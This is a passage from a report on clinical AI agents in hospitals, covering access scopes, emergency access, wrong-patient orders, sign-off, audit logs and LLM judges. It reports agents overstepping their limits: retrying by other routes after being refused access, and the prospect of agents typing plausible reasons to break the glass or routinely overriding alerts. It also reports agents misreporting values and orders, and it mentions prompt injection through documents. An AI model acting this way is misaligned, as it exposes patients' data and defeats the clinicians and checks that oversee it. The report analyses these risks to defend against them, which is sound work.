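The Medicare incident differs from the other breaches described here because the agent went beyond its authorised access. Better documentation of the statistics might not have prevented it, but the agent's persistence is relevant to poorly documented hospital systems, where agents often have to try again. Trying another code is good practice when a search for potassium returns nothing, but trying another route after the system refuses a request for lack of permission is a breach. An agent can tell these situations apart only if the system responds differently to each. Some record systems silently omit restricted data from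 search results, so the agent may see the same empty reply in both cases.

### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Surveys suggest that unapproved AI is common in healthcare. The digital security company Imprivata commissioned one of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, whose results appear in Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*. Of these officials, 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. The survey also found that 28% of health organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. (These two figures also add up to 72%, but they answer a different question.)

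Imprivata stands to gain from the result, because hospitals that worry about unapproved agents are more likely to buy security products. Its chief medical officer used the occasion to argue that an agent's credentials should cover only one task for a limited time. This may be good advice, but Imprivata would also profit from it.

The 72% also covers very different uses of AI. A secretary polishing an email with a chatbot counts the same as an agent changing orders, and an official could answer yes because of one unapproved tool in a hospital with thousands of staff. Only 28% of organisations run agents in production, so many of the unapproved deployments are probably simpler tools.

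According to 葉, a HIPAA Journal survey of hospital employees found that 40% had noticed colleagues using unapproved AI tools and 20% admitted to using them. Several people can notice the same user, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that half the users were hiding it. For example, if two people in a team of ten use such a tool and four of the others notice, 20% are users and 40% have noticed a colleague using one. People may also hesitate to admit to breaking a rule, so the 20% could be too low.

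Neither percentage measures how many of these people entered patient data. Lake Burien's employee did, but someone can ask a chatbot to explain a drug interaction without disclosing anything about a patient.

### Why there is no breach rate per task

A hospital cannot calculate an agent's rate of privacy breaches per task from these incidents and surveys. That requires the number of breaches and the total number of tasks, but news reports cover only some of the breaches and leave out the tasks that went well.

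They also miss the breaches that nobody noticed. The Ontario hospital found out at once because the tool emailed its summary to the people in the meeting. If the tool had sent the transcript only to the former doctor, the hospital might never have learned of the recording. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, and 葉 report that the uploads at Weill Cornell took place between 10 and 20 June 2026, but the medical centre first learned of them on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last one. If an agent opens 30 unnecessary notes before giving a correct answer, that is even harder to notice, because the user sees only the answer.

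The number of privacy breaches also depends on the unit counted. The Johns Hopkins spreadsheet exposed the data of 3,182 patients in what appears to have been one upload, while the Lake Burien employee exposed the data of 12 patients in several. A hospital measuring an agent's breaches might count tasks with at least one breach, patients affected or records opened without need. A single careless query could look negligible by the first measure and serious by the third.

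EHR-RobustGym comes closer to a rate, since the number of questions is known. But its questions were written to test the privacy rule, so they include far more cases where an agent is likely to break it than a normal working day would. A hospital could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of its agents' tasks and comparing what each agent opened or sent with what the task required. The audit log could show what the agent opened or sent, but reviewers would need to ask staff who know the unwritten rules what the task required.

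## Access limits and clinician sign-off

When a doctor orders potassium, the EHR checks whether the doctor's account is allowed to order drugs, a warning may appear, a pharmacist reviews the order, and a nurse scans the patient's wristband before giving the dose. Hospitals designed these checks for people, who get tired, lose track of what they were doing and click on the wrong name. Agents make different mistakes, so some of the checks may work better on agents than on people, and others may hardly work at all.

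### Whose account the agent uses

Most EHRs assign permissions by role. A billing clerk's account can read diagnoses but not order drugs, and a nurse's account can record a blood pressure but perhaps not sign for an opioid. Roles have to be broad because nobody can predict which patients a doctor will see in an emergency. A doctor's account may therefore be able to open thousands of records. Lack of time and fear of getting caught keep the doctor out of most of them, but an agent with the same account could open them all in an afternoon.

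The simplest way to connect an agent is to let it use the clinician's account, and some vendors advertise this as a safety feature. With Scalekit's *SMART App on FHIR MCP server for AI agents*, every action runs as the user who authorised it. Of the product's 81 tools for agents, 32 write to the record and another 16 count as destructive. Fire Arrow's *AI agents on FHIR* promises audit logs that record an agent's reads under the clinician's identity instead of a generic AI account. The agent then can't see anything the clinician can't, and reviewers always have a person to ask about each access. But unless the log also records the agent, nobody can tell later whether a clinician opened 300 records or her agent did. Bettelheim also mentions the risk that an outsider hides instructions in a document the agent reads. If that happens, the outsider can use whatever the clinician's account allows.

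The text of an entry does not reliably show who wrote it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a test in which 49 health professionals judged whether GPT-3.5 or a doctor had written replies to patients. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors', which is no better than chance.

An agent with its own account is easy to identify, but if it serves the whole hospital, that account must have access to everything that any of the agent's users may see. A receptionist could then ask the agent about a psychiatric note that the receptionist's own account cannot open.

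It is safer to record both identities. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses the term "delegated authority" for an arrangement in which a user explicitly lets an agent act for them within limits. *AI Identity* (2026) explains the technical steps. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to the login server, which returns a new token with the user and the agent in separate fields. For the potassium task, such a token might contain:

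```
user:      Dr Novak
agent:     ordering-agent
patient:   S123
may do:    read observations, create medication requests
expires:   10:30
```

The record system can then apply different rules to Dr Novak and her agent, for example by letting her sign orders but letting the agent only pend them. This becomes harder when the agent passes part of the job to another agent, because no standard format exists for recording a chain of delegation.

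HL7 also has a guide for marking data in the record that AI has influenced. *AGENT-O* (2026) says the guide covers where the data came from and what part people played. An August session of Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) included a live rollout in German outpatient care. If an AI scribe invented an aspirin allergy, such a mark would at least give the next reader a reason to ask the patient.

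### Permissions for one patient and one task

Apps that connect to an EHR through FHIR usually get their permissions, called "scopes", through SMART, a set of login rules. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a scope specifies whose data an app can access, which kind of record and which actions it can take. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` lets an app read (r) and search (s) one patient's observations. The other letters are c for create, u for update and d for delete.

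Limiting an agent to one patient is fairly easy. If an app's scope begins with "patient", the EHR restricts the app to one patient at launch, so an agent that confuses two people should not be able to write to the wrong chart. Scopes that begin with "user" cover every patient the clinician can access, and "system" scopes work without any user.

Limiting an agent to one task is harder, because scopes apply to kinds of record.

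| Task | Scope | What else the scope allows |
|---|---|---|
| Record a blood pressure | `patient/Observation.c` | Recording any other observation, such as a potassium result |
| Move one appointment | `user/Appointment.cruds` | Changing or deleting every appointment the clinician can access |
| Watch for dangerous laboratory results | `system/Observation.rs` | Reading every observation the server makes available to the app |

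HL7 points out that the blood pressure scope is broader than its purpose. The small model that filed a normal blood pressure as a diastolic pressure of 118 would have stayed within that scope.

Some convenient options widen access further. A scope with an asterisk in place of the record type covers all current types and any the hospital adds later, such as genetic data. The `offline_access` option lets an app renew its access after the user has gone offline. An agent may need this to finish a long task, but it also lets the agent keep working after the doctor has gone home.

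A hospital can narrow a scope with a filter, for example to observations in the "laboratory" category. The filter relies on the category code in each record, so poor coding can make it too strict or too loose. If potassium results from a ward's own analyser lack the laboratory category, an agent limited to laboratory results will not find them. If someone has filed a drug screen as a vital sign, an agent limited to vital signs can read it. According to HL7's US guide, an app with permission for either of a record's two categories can read that record. Filters based on value sets would fit many tasks better, but HL7 still classes them as experimental, and they would depend on correct mappings.

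Newer designs tie permissions more closely to a purpose. The Argonaut Project's draft standard, *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), has a trusted organisation sign a ticket that states whose data the app may access, within what limits and, where relevant, for whom. The example ticket covers one patient's immunisations and allergies and expires after an hour. The draft does not distinguish AI agents from apps that people operate, and leaves hospitals or networks to decide whether to admit agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that choose scopes by comparing each scope's meaning with the task, and others that authorise one tool call at a time.

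In a prototype from the February session of Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), the server limits what each agent can see, removes identifying details before data reaches the model, and requires a person to approve any clinical data the agent writes. The prototype came from a two-day experiment, so it shows that the design is feasible but not that it works on a busy ward.

Very tight access limits can lead staff to work around them. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when some hospitals allowed clinicians to open only one patient's record at a time, clinicians responded by using colleagues' log-ins or giving orders verbally. Staff may similarly give an agent a broader account if it keeps failing because its permissions are too narrow, and such failures will be more frequent in a poorly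 documented system.

### Emergency access

Clinicians must be able to override some access restrictions in an emergency, which hospitals call "breaking the glass". When a doctor tries to open a restricted record, such as that of a colleague or a psychiatric patient, the EHR displays a warning and requires a reason. The doctor selects "emergency treatment", retypes a password in some systems, and can then open the record. The privacy office may ask the doctor about it afterwards.

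This procedure does not stop a determined snoop at the time. It works because most people hesitate when they have to give a reason that somebody may check. An agent has no job to lose, and a language model fills in the reason like any other field. OpenAI's agent in Australia looked for another way to get access after it failed to get non-public data. A hospital agent could get past a warning screen more easily, by typing a plausible reason and pressing the button.

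A hospital can let agents request emergency access but leave the decision to a person. *AI Identity* describes a login method that would suit this. The agent sends its request to the identity system, which prompts the user on their own phone, and the agent gets a token only if the user approves. The prompt should state which record the agent is requesting and why. But a doctor who receives twenty prompts in a shift will probably start approving them by reflex.

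### Confirming the patient

An action can be within an account's permissions and still affect the wrong patient. Weatherford and colleagues report that surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as the patient due for the operation. To prevent such errors, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, requires staff to use at least two identifiers when they provide care. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* applies this rule to order entry. A name and a date of birth would usually distinguish two patients with the same name.

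For a long time hospitals knew little about how often doctors placed orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports that voluntary reports suggested nine cases a year at an average hospital. Researchers then found a way to detect such errors from the behaviour of doctors who notice them:

```
10:02   Dr Novak orders potassium for patient A
10:05   Dr Novak cancels the order
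10:07   Dr Novak orders potassium for patient B
```

A retract-and-reorder event occurs when a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes and then places it for a different patient within the next 10. A program searches the EHR's data for these events. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of them and confirmed 170 (76%) as wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders, affecting one inpatient in 37.

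Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. Some clinicians saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. Others had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could place an order. Compared with a control group that saw neither prompt, clicking reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% and typing reduced them by 40%. Typing probably works better because a person can click without reading.

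The extra time is small for each order, but it adds up. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians needed 6.2 seconds to re-enter a patient's details at first and 4.0 once they were used to it. Five New York emergency departments tried a confirmation screen with a compulsory 2.5-second pause. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and that each error averted took 1.5 hours of doctors' time. That is about three seconds per order. There was no randomised control group, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

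Patient photographs take no extra time once a hospital has them. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of such an event when a child's record had a photo. Patients with photos may differ from those without, but a randomised trial also favours photos. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US health agency AHRQ, reports that a photo at the edge of the screen worked about as well as a pop-up that doctors had to click away.

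US guidance used to recommend that clinicians have only one record open at a time, but a trial did not show that this limit reduced errors. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* describes the trial, in which 3,356 clinicians could open either one record or up to four. The two groups' error rates were 88 and 91 per 100,000 sessions. The trial could not rule out a difference, because clinicians allowed up to four records usually had only one open anyway. The guidance no longer includes the limit.

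Agents might place fewer wrong-patient orders than clinicians do. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in interviews held soon after the errors, clinicians blamed interruptions for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders and a click on the neighbouring name for 10.6%. Telephone calls don't interrupt an agent, and a patient scope can restrict it to one patient's chart in advance.

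Prompts to enter the patient's initials, sex and age are nearly useless against an agent, though. A doctor who is thinking of Mrs Jones but has opened Mr Smith's chart will type Mrs Jones's initials and notice the mismatch. An agent that has opened the wrong chart can copy those details from it and pass every time. The models that copied diagnosis codes from another patient's visits had the conflicting details in their input and rarely flagged them. A useful check would compare the chart with something outside it, such as the patient named in the doctor's original request.

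The measure of these errors also stops working. It detects only mistakes that the clinician notices and corrects within minutes, and an agent that does not detect that it has the wrong patient will not cancel the order. Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders, but if an agent works under a doctor's account, the program may treat its orders as the doctor's. An agent that retries an order for technical reasons could then produce false alarms, and one that never corrects itself would make the doctor look unusually careful.

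### From a pended order to the bedside

The agent fills in the drug, dose, route and time on a pended order. A clinician opens the order, changes it if necessary and signs it. The order then goes to the pharmacy queue, where a pharmacist compares it with the patient's allergies, other drugs and, ideally, kidney function. Finally, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's barcode, and the software checks both against the order.

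Long before AI, hospitals had one clinician enter orders and another countersign them. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* compared two such arrangements in the neonatal ward of Besat hospital, each for two months. In the first, doctors entered drug orders and nurses countersigned. In the second, nurses entered the orders and doctors countersigned. The software showed its warnings to the doctor in both cases, at entry in the first and at countersignature in the second. Hospitals that use agents also need to decide when warnings appear, because the clinician who signs an order may never learn of a warning shown only while the agent was preparing it. An agent that submits orders through FHIR might not trigger the on-screen warning at all.

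*Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) combined nine trials and found 15% fewer medication errors with electronic measures than with usual care. Most of the trials tested decision support that went beyond alerts, such as insulin calculators, and together these showed a 20% reduction. The one trial of alerts alone showed a 3% reduction, which could be due to chance. The trials differed greatly, and the researchers excluded three outliers (with all 12 trials, the reduction was 30%), so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital.

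Alerts do little partly because doctors see too many of them and learn to dismiss them, as at the children's hospital in San Francisco before the 38½-tablet overdose. The override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss, is hard to interpret by itself. If only five of 100 warnings matter, a doctor is right to dismiss the other 95, but may stop reading them and dismiss all 100.

An agent could consider the hundredth warning as carefully as the first, because it doesn't get tired. But it could also choose "benefit outweighs risk" as its override reason every time, because that lets it finish the task. Hospitals could prevent this by letting agents respond to a warning only by changing the order that triggered it or passing the warning on to a person.

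For risky drugs such as insulin, many hospitals also require an independent double check, in which a second nurse calculates the dose without seeing the first nurse's result. The check adds little if the second nurse only looks at the first nurse's figure and agrees. A second agent can easily repeat a calculation, but to catch a wrong code it has to use another source, such as the laboratory's own system.

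Barcode checks don't depend on who wrote the order, so they work as well for an agent's orders as for a doctor's. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which facilities that identified patients electronically had less than a third as many blood samples from the wrong patient as those that did so manually, though the facilities may have differed in other ways. Staff can defeat the check by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bed. Even scanning the real wristband doesn't check whether the order itself is correct, as the San Francisco overdose showed.

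### Errors that order-entry checks miss

The most detailed evidence on the gaps in these checks comes from an Australian children's hospital. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) reviewed 35,322 drug orders from just after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing in 2016, and from one and four years later. Pharmacists found 1,315 errors that could have caused at least moderate harm, and judged that the design or use of the software had contributed to 428 of them.

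The rate of such errors fell from 1.49 per 100 orders to 0.87 after a year of experience with the software, but after four years it was 1.11, which was not significantly different from the initial rate.

In 2021, the pharmacists entered all 428 faulty orders into a test copy of the current system. At the point of prescribing, it had a safeguard against 140 of them, about a third, and none against the other 288. The safeguard was guidance in 99 cases, such as a ready-made dose for the patient's condition. It was an alert that the doctor could close in 30 cases, an alert that required a reason in one, and a hard stop in only ten.

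Many of the errors were duplicate prescriptions. In some cases two doctors had the same chart open, and one did not refresh the screen before ordering. An agent makes the same mistake if it reads the medication list at the start of a task and places the order 30 tool calls later. It can avoid this by fetching the list immediately before it places the order. Raban and colleagues warn that duplicate alerts, an obvious remedy, produce many irrelevant interruptions and miss drugs that are still on paper charts.

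Other errors arose when a doctor edited a ready-made order, for example by changing an anti-nausea drug from a drip to a tablet but leaving in the instruction to infuse it over 15 minutes. A language model would probably spot this contradiction, so agents might also serve as an extra check on orders that people write. The study covers one hospital, and its harm ratings are pharmacists' estimates of what could have happened. Still, a hospital that plans to rely on its existing order checks to contain an agent should first test them with orders it knows to be wrong, as these pharmacists did.

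### The dispute over sign-off

Because the automatic checks miss so much, many proposals for clinical agents rely on clinician sign-off. Defenders of sign-off argue that it keeps a responsible expert in charge who has met the patient and may know things the record doesn't contain. For example, a doctor who has just seen a patient vomit would not sign an order for tablets, whatever the chart says. The clinician is also usually accountable for the order, and so has a reason to read it.

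Much of the experience with reviewing AI drafts comes from replies to patients' messages. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, concluded that AI can reduce doctors' workload and inform patients better, but only if a clinician reviews each reply before it is sent, according to TechTarget's summary of their article in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. This suggests that they were not approving drafts without checking them.

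Critics reply that the signature will become a formality as clinicians have more drafts to sign and come to trust the agent. The pilots don't disprove this, because they took place when the drafts still needed a lot of work, and a doctor may edit a wordy message for length without checking its facts. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings. If careful review takes as long as writing, a hospital that bought the agent to save time has a reason to want less careful review. In the Imprivata survey, 88% of officials expected agents to work with at least some autonomy, so the number of items to sign will probably grow.

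Even well-earned trust in an agent can be a risk, because a doctor who rarely sees errors may become worse at catching them. Suppose an agent prepares 200 orders a day and 10 are wrong. The doctor who signs them expects errors and catches eight, so two get through. A better version of the agent makes only two errors a day. After months of seeing almost nothing wrong, the doctor catches only half the errors, but patients are still safer because just one gets through. Then the laboratory changes its codes without telling anyone, and the agent goes back to making 10 errors a day. The doctor still catches only half, so five get through.

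Critics are right that a clinician's signature becomes a weaker check as the agent improves, but removing it would be worse, as its defenders argue, at least while agents are as unreliable as in the tests described earlier. How well sign-off works depends largely on what the hospital asks clinicians to sign. A clinician can review twenty unusual orders a day with the reasons attached, but may start approving orders by reflex when faced with 200 routine ones. A hospital could also occasionally put known errors in a test queue to check whether its clinicians still catch them.

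A drafted reply can also disclose a patient's confidential information to someone else who reads it, and this risk is hard to see in the text. The review of AI-drafted replies includes a test of GPT-4 on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, some of them written by a proxy such as a parent. The model correctly identified the sender in 76% of the proxy messages and disclosed confidential information without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases. A clinician who approves a reply because its medical content is correct may not consider who will read it.

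### A wrong code behind the right name

Clinicians can't catch a wrong drug code by reading an order more carefully before they sign it, because the order screen shows the drug's name but not its code. Marsolo and colleagues found heparin orders under the code for lidocaine cream. A doctor signing one of these orders reads "heparin" and has no reason to object, but a program that looks for blood thinners by code will miss the order.

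The same applies to the data behind an order. In the invented dialysis case, an agent used a potassium result of 3.0 from the wrong fluid and ordered potassium for a patient who already had too much. Most of the checks would let this order through.

| Check | What it compares | Result for this order |
|---|---|---|
| Role and scope | The request with the account's permissions | Passes |
| Identity prompt | The intended patient with the open chart | Passes |
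| Potassium warning | The order with the latest result coded as blood potassium | Passes, since 3.0 is low |
| Clinician's signature | The order with what the clinician sees and knows | Probably passes if the screen shows only "potassium 3.0" |
| Pharmacist | The order with dose limits and the rest of the chart | May fail, if the pharmacist looks at kidney function or earlier results |
| Barcode scan | The drug and wristband with the order | Passes |

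The pharmacist and the clinician are the only ones in this list who might look beyond the coded result, and what they look at depends partly on the screen. A typical explanation for the order might read "Potassium 3.0 (low), today 09:00". A more useful one would include where the number came from:

```
Order:             potassium chloride, 50 mEq by mouth
Reason:            potassium 3.0, today 09:00
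Local test:        K-DF
Specimen:          not recorded
Mapping:           proposed by software, not confirmed
Previous result:   5.8, today 06:00 (local test K-S)
```

A doctor could see within seconds that the two results need an explanation. Showing the extra lines for every order would add to the clutter that people already ignore, so a hospital might show them only when a mapping is unconfirmed or two recent results disagree. To do this, the hospital has to know which mappings are unconfirmed.

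## Audit logs, monitoring and automated checks

An order based on the wrong potassium result can pass every check before it reaches the patient. The hospital may still discover the error later if staff look up what the agent did, a change in the statistics reveals a fault, or a nurse reports a strange order. Researchers are also testing whether a second AI model can review the first one's work.

### What an audit log holds

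An audit log is the automatic record of who opened or changed which patient data, and when. The standards body ISO (2021) requires every entry to identify at least the user, the patient, the action and the time. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* includes an extract from an Epic log, shortened here:

```
User   Patient   Action                                   Time
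A      1         Flowsheets data saved                    2:14:25
A      1         Chart review encounters tab selected     2:15:00
A      1         Flowsheets data copied forward           2:21:32
A      1         Chart review medications tab selected    2:22:23
```

The last line shows that user A opened the medication list at 2:22, but not which drug A was looking for or whether A read the list correctly.

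Clinicians don't normally see the audit log, but it can matter in a malpractice case. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* explains that the log can show whether somebody changed a reading after the EHR captured it, or whether a doctor saw an important note immediately or hours later. This evidence depends on accurate times, and the 2025 version of ONC's *Auditable events and tamper resistance*, a guide to US certification, requires synchronised clocks.

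Hospitals have long used these logs to investigate privacy breaches. If a patient complains that a neighbour on the staff knows about her pregnancy, the privacy office can list everyone who opened her record, or every record that one employee opened. Software can also compare the log with rotas and appointments to look for improper access that nobody has complained about. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* takes this approach, treating access as normal when the employee is responsible for the patient during that shift.

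The comparison works only if the hospital has written down which staff are responsible for which patients. If doctors on two wards informally cover for each other at night, the software will flag every covering doctor, and the privacy office may start to ignore the flags.

Agents make audit logs even harder to interpret. A doctor who opens 400 charts in one night is probably doing something improper, but an agent that does so may have been asked to find patients who missed a potassium test. A reviewer needs to know the task to tell the difference, and ISO's format has a purpose-of-use field that could record it. *Test Procedure for §170.302.r Audit Log* (2010) already quoted the US health department's view that a program could perform any of the logged actions.

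A complete audit log would show that an agent searched the laboratory results and then ordered potassium, but not that it mistook a dialysis fluid result for a blood result. To detect that mistake, the hospital also has to keep the agent's own record of each query, reply and order, which AI researchers call a trajectory.

ONC's *HTI 5 Proposed Rule Overview Presentation* (2026) listed the US requirement for audit logs among the certification criteria to remove. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule in October cut 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34. Gayed (2026) writes in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an article for investors, that the rule kept every privacy and security requirement.

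### How the number of alerts reveals a broken rule

An audit log is most useful once somebody suspects a problem. A reminder that has stopped appearing may arouse no suspicion, as happened with the thyroid reminder at Brigham. In Wright and colleagues' survey of 29 chief medical information officers, user reports had revealed such faults at 24 of the organisations, and reviews of performance data at only six. Eighteen of the officers had little or no confidence that their hospital would catch every fault before it reached users.

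Hospitals can look for these faults by counting how often each alert appears and using a method such as a control chart, which compares each new count with the alert's usual range. For counts of this kind, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. If an alert appears 81 times in an average month, the standard deviation is about 9, and a chart with limits of three standard deviations flags any month below 54 or above 108. Other tests can detect slower changes, such as eight months in a row below the average.

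In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017), Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues examined five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic. One researcher inspected a graph of each alert and picked out 21 with unusual changes. The team confirmed that four of these alerts were broken, which neither analysts nor users had noticed. Eight of the other changes were expected, and the team could not explain the remaining nine.

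| Alert | What had changed | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Use the special order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | The pharmacy's new drug list contained a different enoxaparin record | From 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 |
| Record the height of blood-cancer patients | The department named in the rule no longer existed in the EHR | Fell to zero |
| Give the flu vaccine before discharge | Nobody had switched the rule back on for the season | No alerts in two winters |
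| Prescribe a drug against clotting for heart disease | Somebody had edited the list of drugs in the rule | At least doubled |

The enoxaparin fault came from a local convention. The hospital had created a dummy drug record that triggered the alert and sent doctors to the order form. During routine maintenance, the pharmacy made a new list with the real drug record instead, which did not trigger the alert. An agent that ordered enoxaparin directly by its real record would also have bypassed the alert.

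Four faults in 8,300 months of alert operation is slightly more than one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. The rate could be higher, because some of the nine unexplained changes may also have been faults.

Control charts were suitable for 154 of the 226 alerts. Of these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 that the researcher had picked out by eye, but also 44 that he had not, so only 29% of the flags matched his judgement. Even fewer of the flagged alerts had confirmed faults. A hospital that relied on these charts would mostly be investigating harmless changes.

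At Mayo Clinic, one such change had a cause outside the software. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user's work. An alert about missing infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, but the technical team found no error in its logic. The team learned by interviewing people on the wards that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear a mask around that time. The dashboards showed only that the count had changed.

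The same method could monitor the data that agents use. Suppose a laboratory normally files 400 potassium results a day under code 2823-3, with a standard deviation of 20, and the count falls to 250 when one analyser starts to use an unmapped code. The drop is far outside the usual range, and the hospital could warn its agents' users the next morning. The chart would not detect a mapping that has been wrong since the laboratory installed the test, because it compares each count only with past counts.

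### Incident reports

People can notice errors that don't change the counts, but what they notice has to reach someone who can act on it. At Brigham, clinicians often knew about faulty alerts, but software developers and patient safety leaders mostly did not.

ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, has run a free and confidential reporting network for problems with medical technology since 1972. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn hospitals, manufacturers and regulators about hazards. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, August 2026) reported that the network had expanded to cover AI errors. ECRI also wants to hear about errors caught before they reached a patient.

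In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. That figure is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how often AI tools make errors. The 35% who were unsure suggest a basic weakness in incident reporting, because people can report only the errors they recognise.

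Many recognised errors also go unreported. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among the year's patient-safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. Before researchers began counting retract-and-reorder events, voluntary reports captured only a tiny share of wrong-patient orders. A drop in reports about an agent could therefore mean either that the agent has improved or that staff have stopped reporting.

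Investigators can use a single report of a mapping error to find other affected patients, but they need the local code and the agent's trajectory. A nurse who reports "wrong potassium order" is unlikely to include these, so the hospital's reporting form could attach them automatically.

### Correcting an entry without erasing it

Suppose an agent files a blood pressure of 118/77 as a diastolic pressure of 118, as a small model did in one test, and a doctor prescribes a stronger drug because of it. If a nurse simply overwrites the 118 with 77, anyone who reads the chart later will wonder why the doctor treated a normal reading. The record therefore has to keep the old value while showing the new one. In simplified form, its history might look like this:

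```
Version   Time    Author            Diastolic   Status
1         10:02   ordering-agent    118         final
2         14:30   Nurse Ames        77          corrected
```

FHIR also has the status "entered in error", which withdraws an entry that should not be there, such as another patient's result. Agents have to respect these labels, but in PatientFlowSynth they did not always do so.

Correcting the original reading doesn't undo what people and programs have already done with it. The Epic log above includes an action called "data copied forward", and a 118 copied this way would stay in the chart. An agent might also have written "severe high blood pressure" in a summary. The audit log can list everyone who opened the reading between 10:02 and 14:30, so staff know whom to tell and which notes to check.

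Fixing a mapping error requires correcting both the mapping table, so that new results get the right code, and the results already in the record, which may otherwise keep the wrong one. If the hospital stored the local code with each result, a program can find and recode the miscoded results. If it didn't, it may be impossible to separate the dialysis-fluid results from genuine blood results.

### AI judges and planted errors

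People cannot read every trajectory, so researchers increasingly use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an agent acted correctly. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges by planting errors in agents' work. The judges were open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the best models now available.

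Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks, all of which had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Agents completed 137 of them, and she scripted the other 56, mostly because agents had produced too few usable medication orders. She then made 416 faulty copies, each with a single error. Another 60 copies had harmless changes, such as reordered fields, to check that the judges were not reacting to the editing itself.

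The judges saw each run separately. Because a judge that flags many faulty runs may also flag many correct ones, Ghafouri measured paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A perfect judge would score 1, and a judge that flags everything would score 0. A judge that flags 60% of faulty runs and 56% of their correct originals would score 0.04, which means it barely distinguishes between them.

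The table shows the average results for judges told to examine each step. It separates errors that changed the agent's final answer from those that did not.

| What the judges saw | Discrimination, same answer | Discrimination, different answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's queries and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
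| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the answer could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. When Ghafouri asked them for an overall verdict instead of a step-by-step review, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as faulty. They did no better when the error had changed the answer, probably because a wrong potassium value looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that cannot look it up.

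Judges' discrimination across all errors was 0.39 higher when they saw the EHR's responses than when they saw only the agent's actions. Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance, and it made them worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a value, possibly because they found its explanation persuasive. In nine of 40 wrong "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

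The rule-based checker and the judges missed different errors. This table shows the share that each detected, with the judges deciding by majority.

| Planted error | Number | Checker | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's record number | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped unit, such as mg for mEq | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Action that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
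| Skipped laboratory check before an order | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |

The checker detected 71% of all errors and the judges detected 87%; together they detected 97%. The errors that both missed were all misreported values, one of the eight error types. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it checked only the order, not how the agent had arrived at it.

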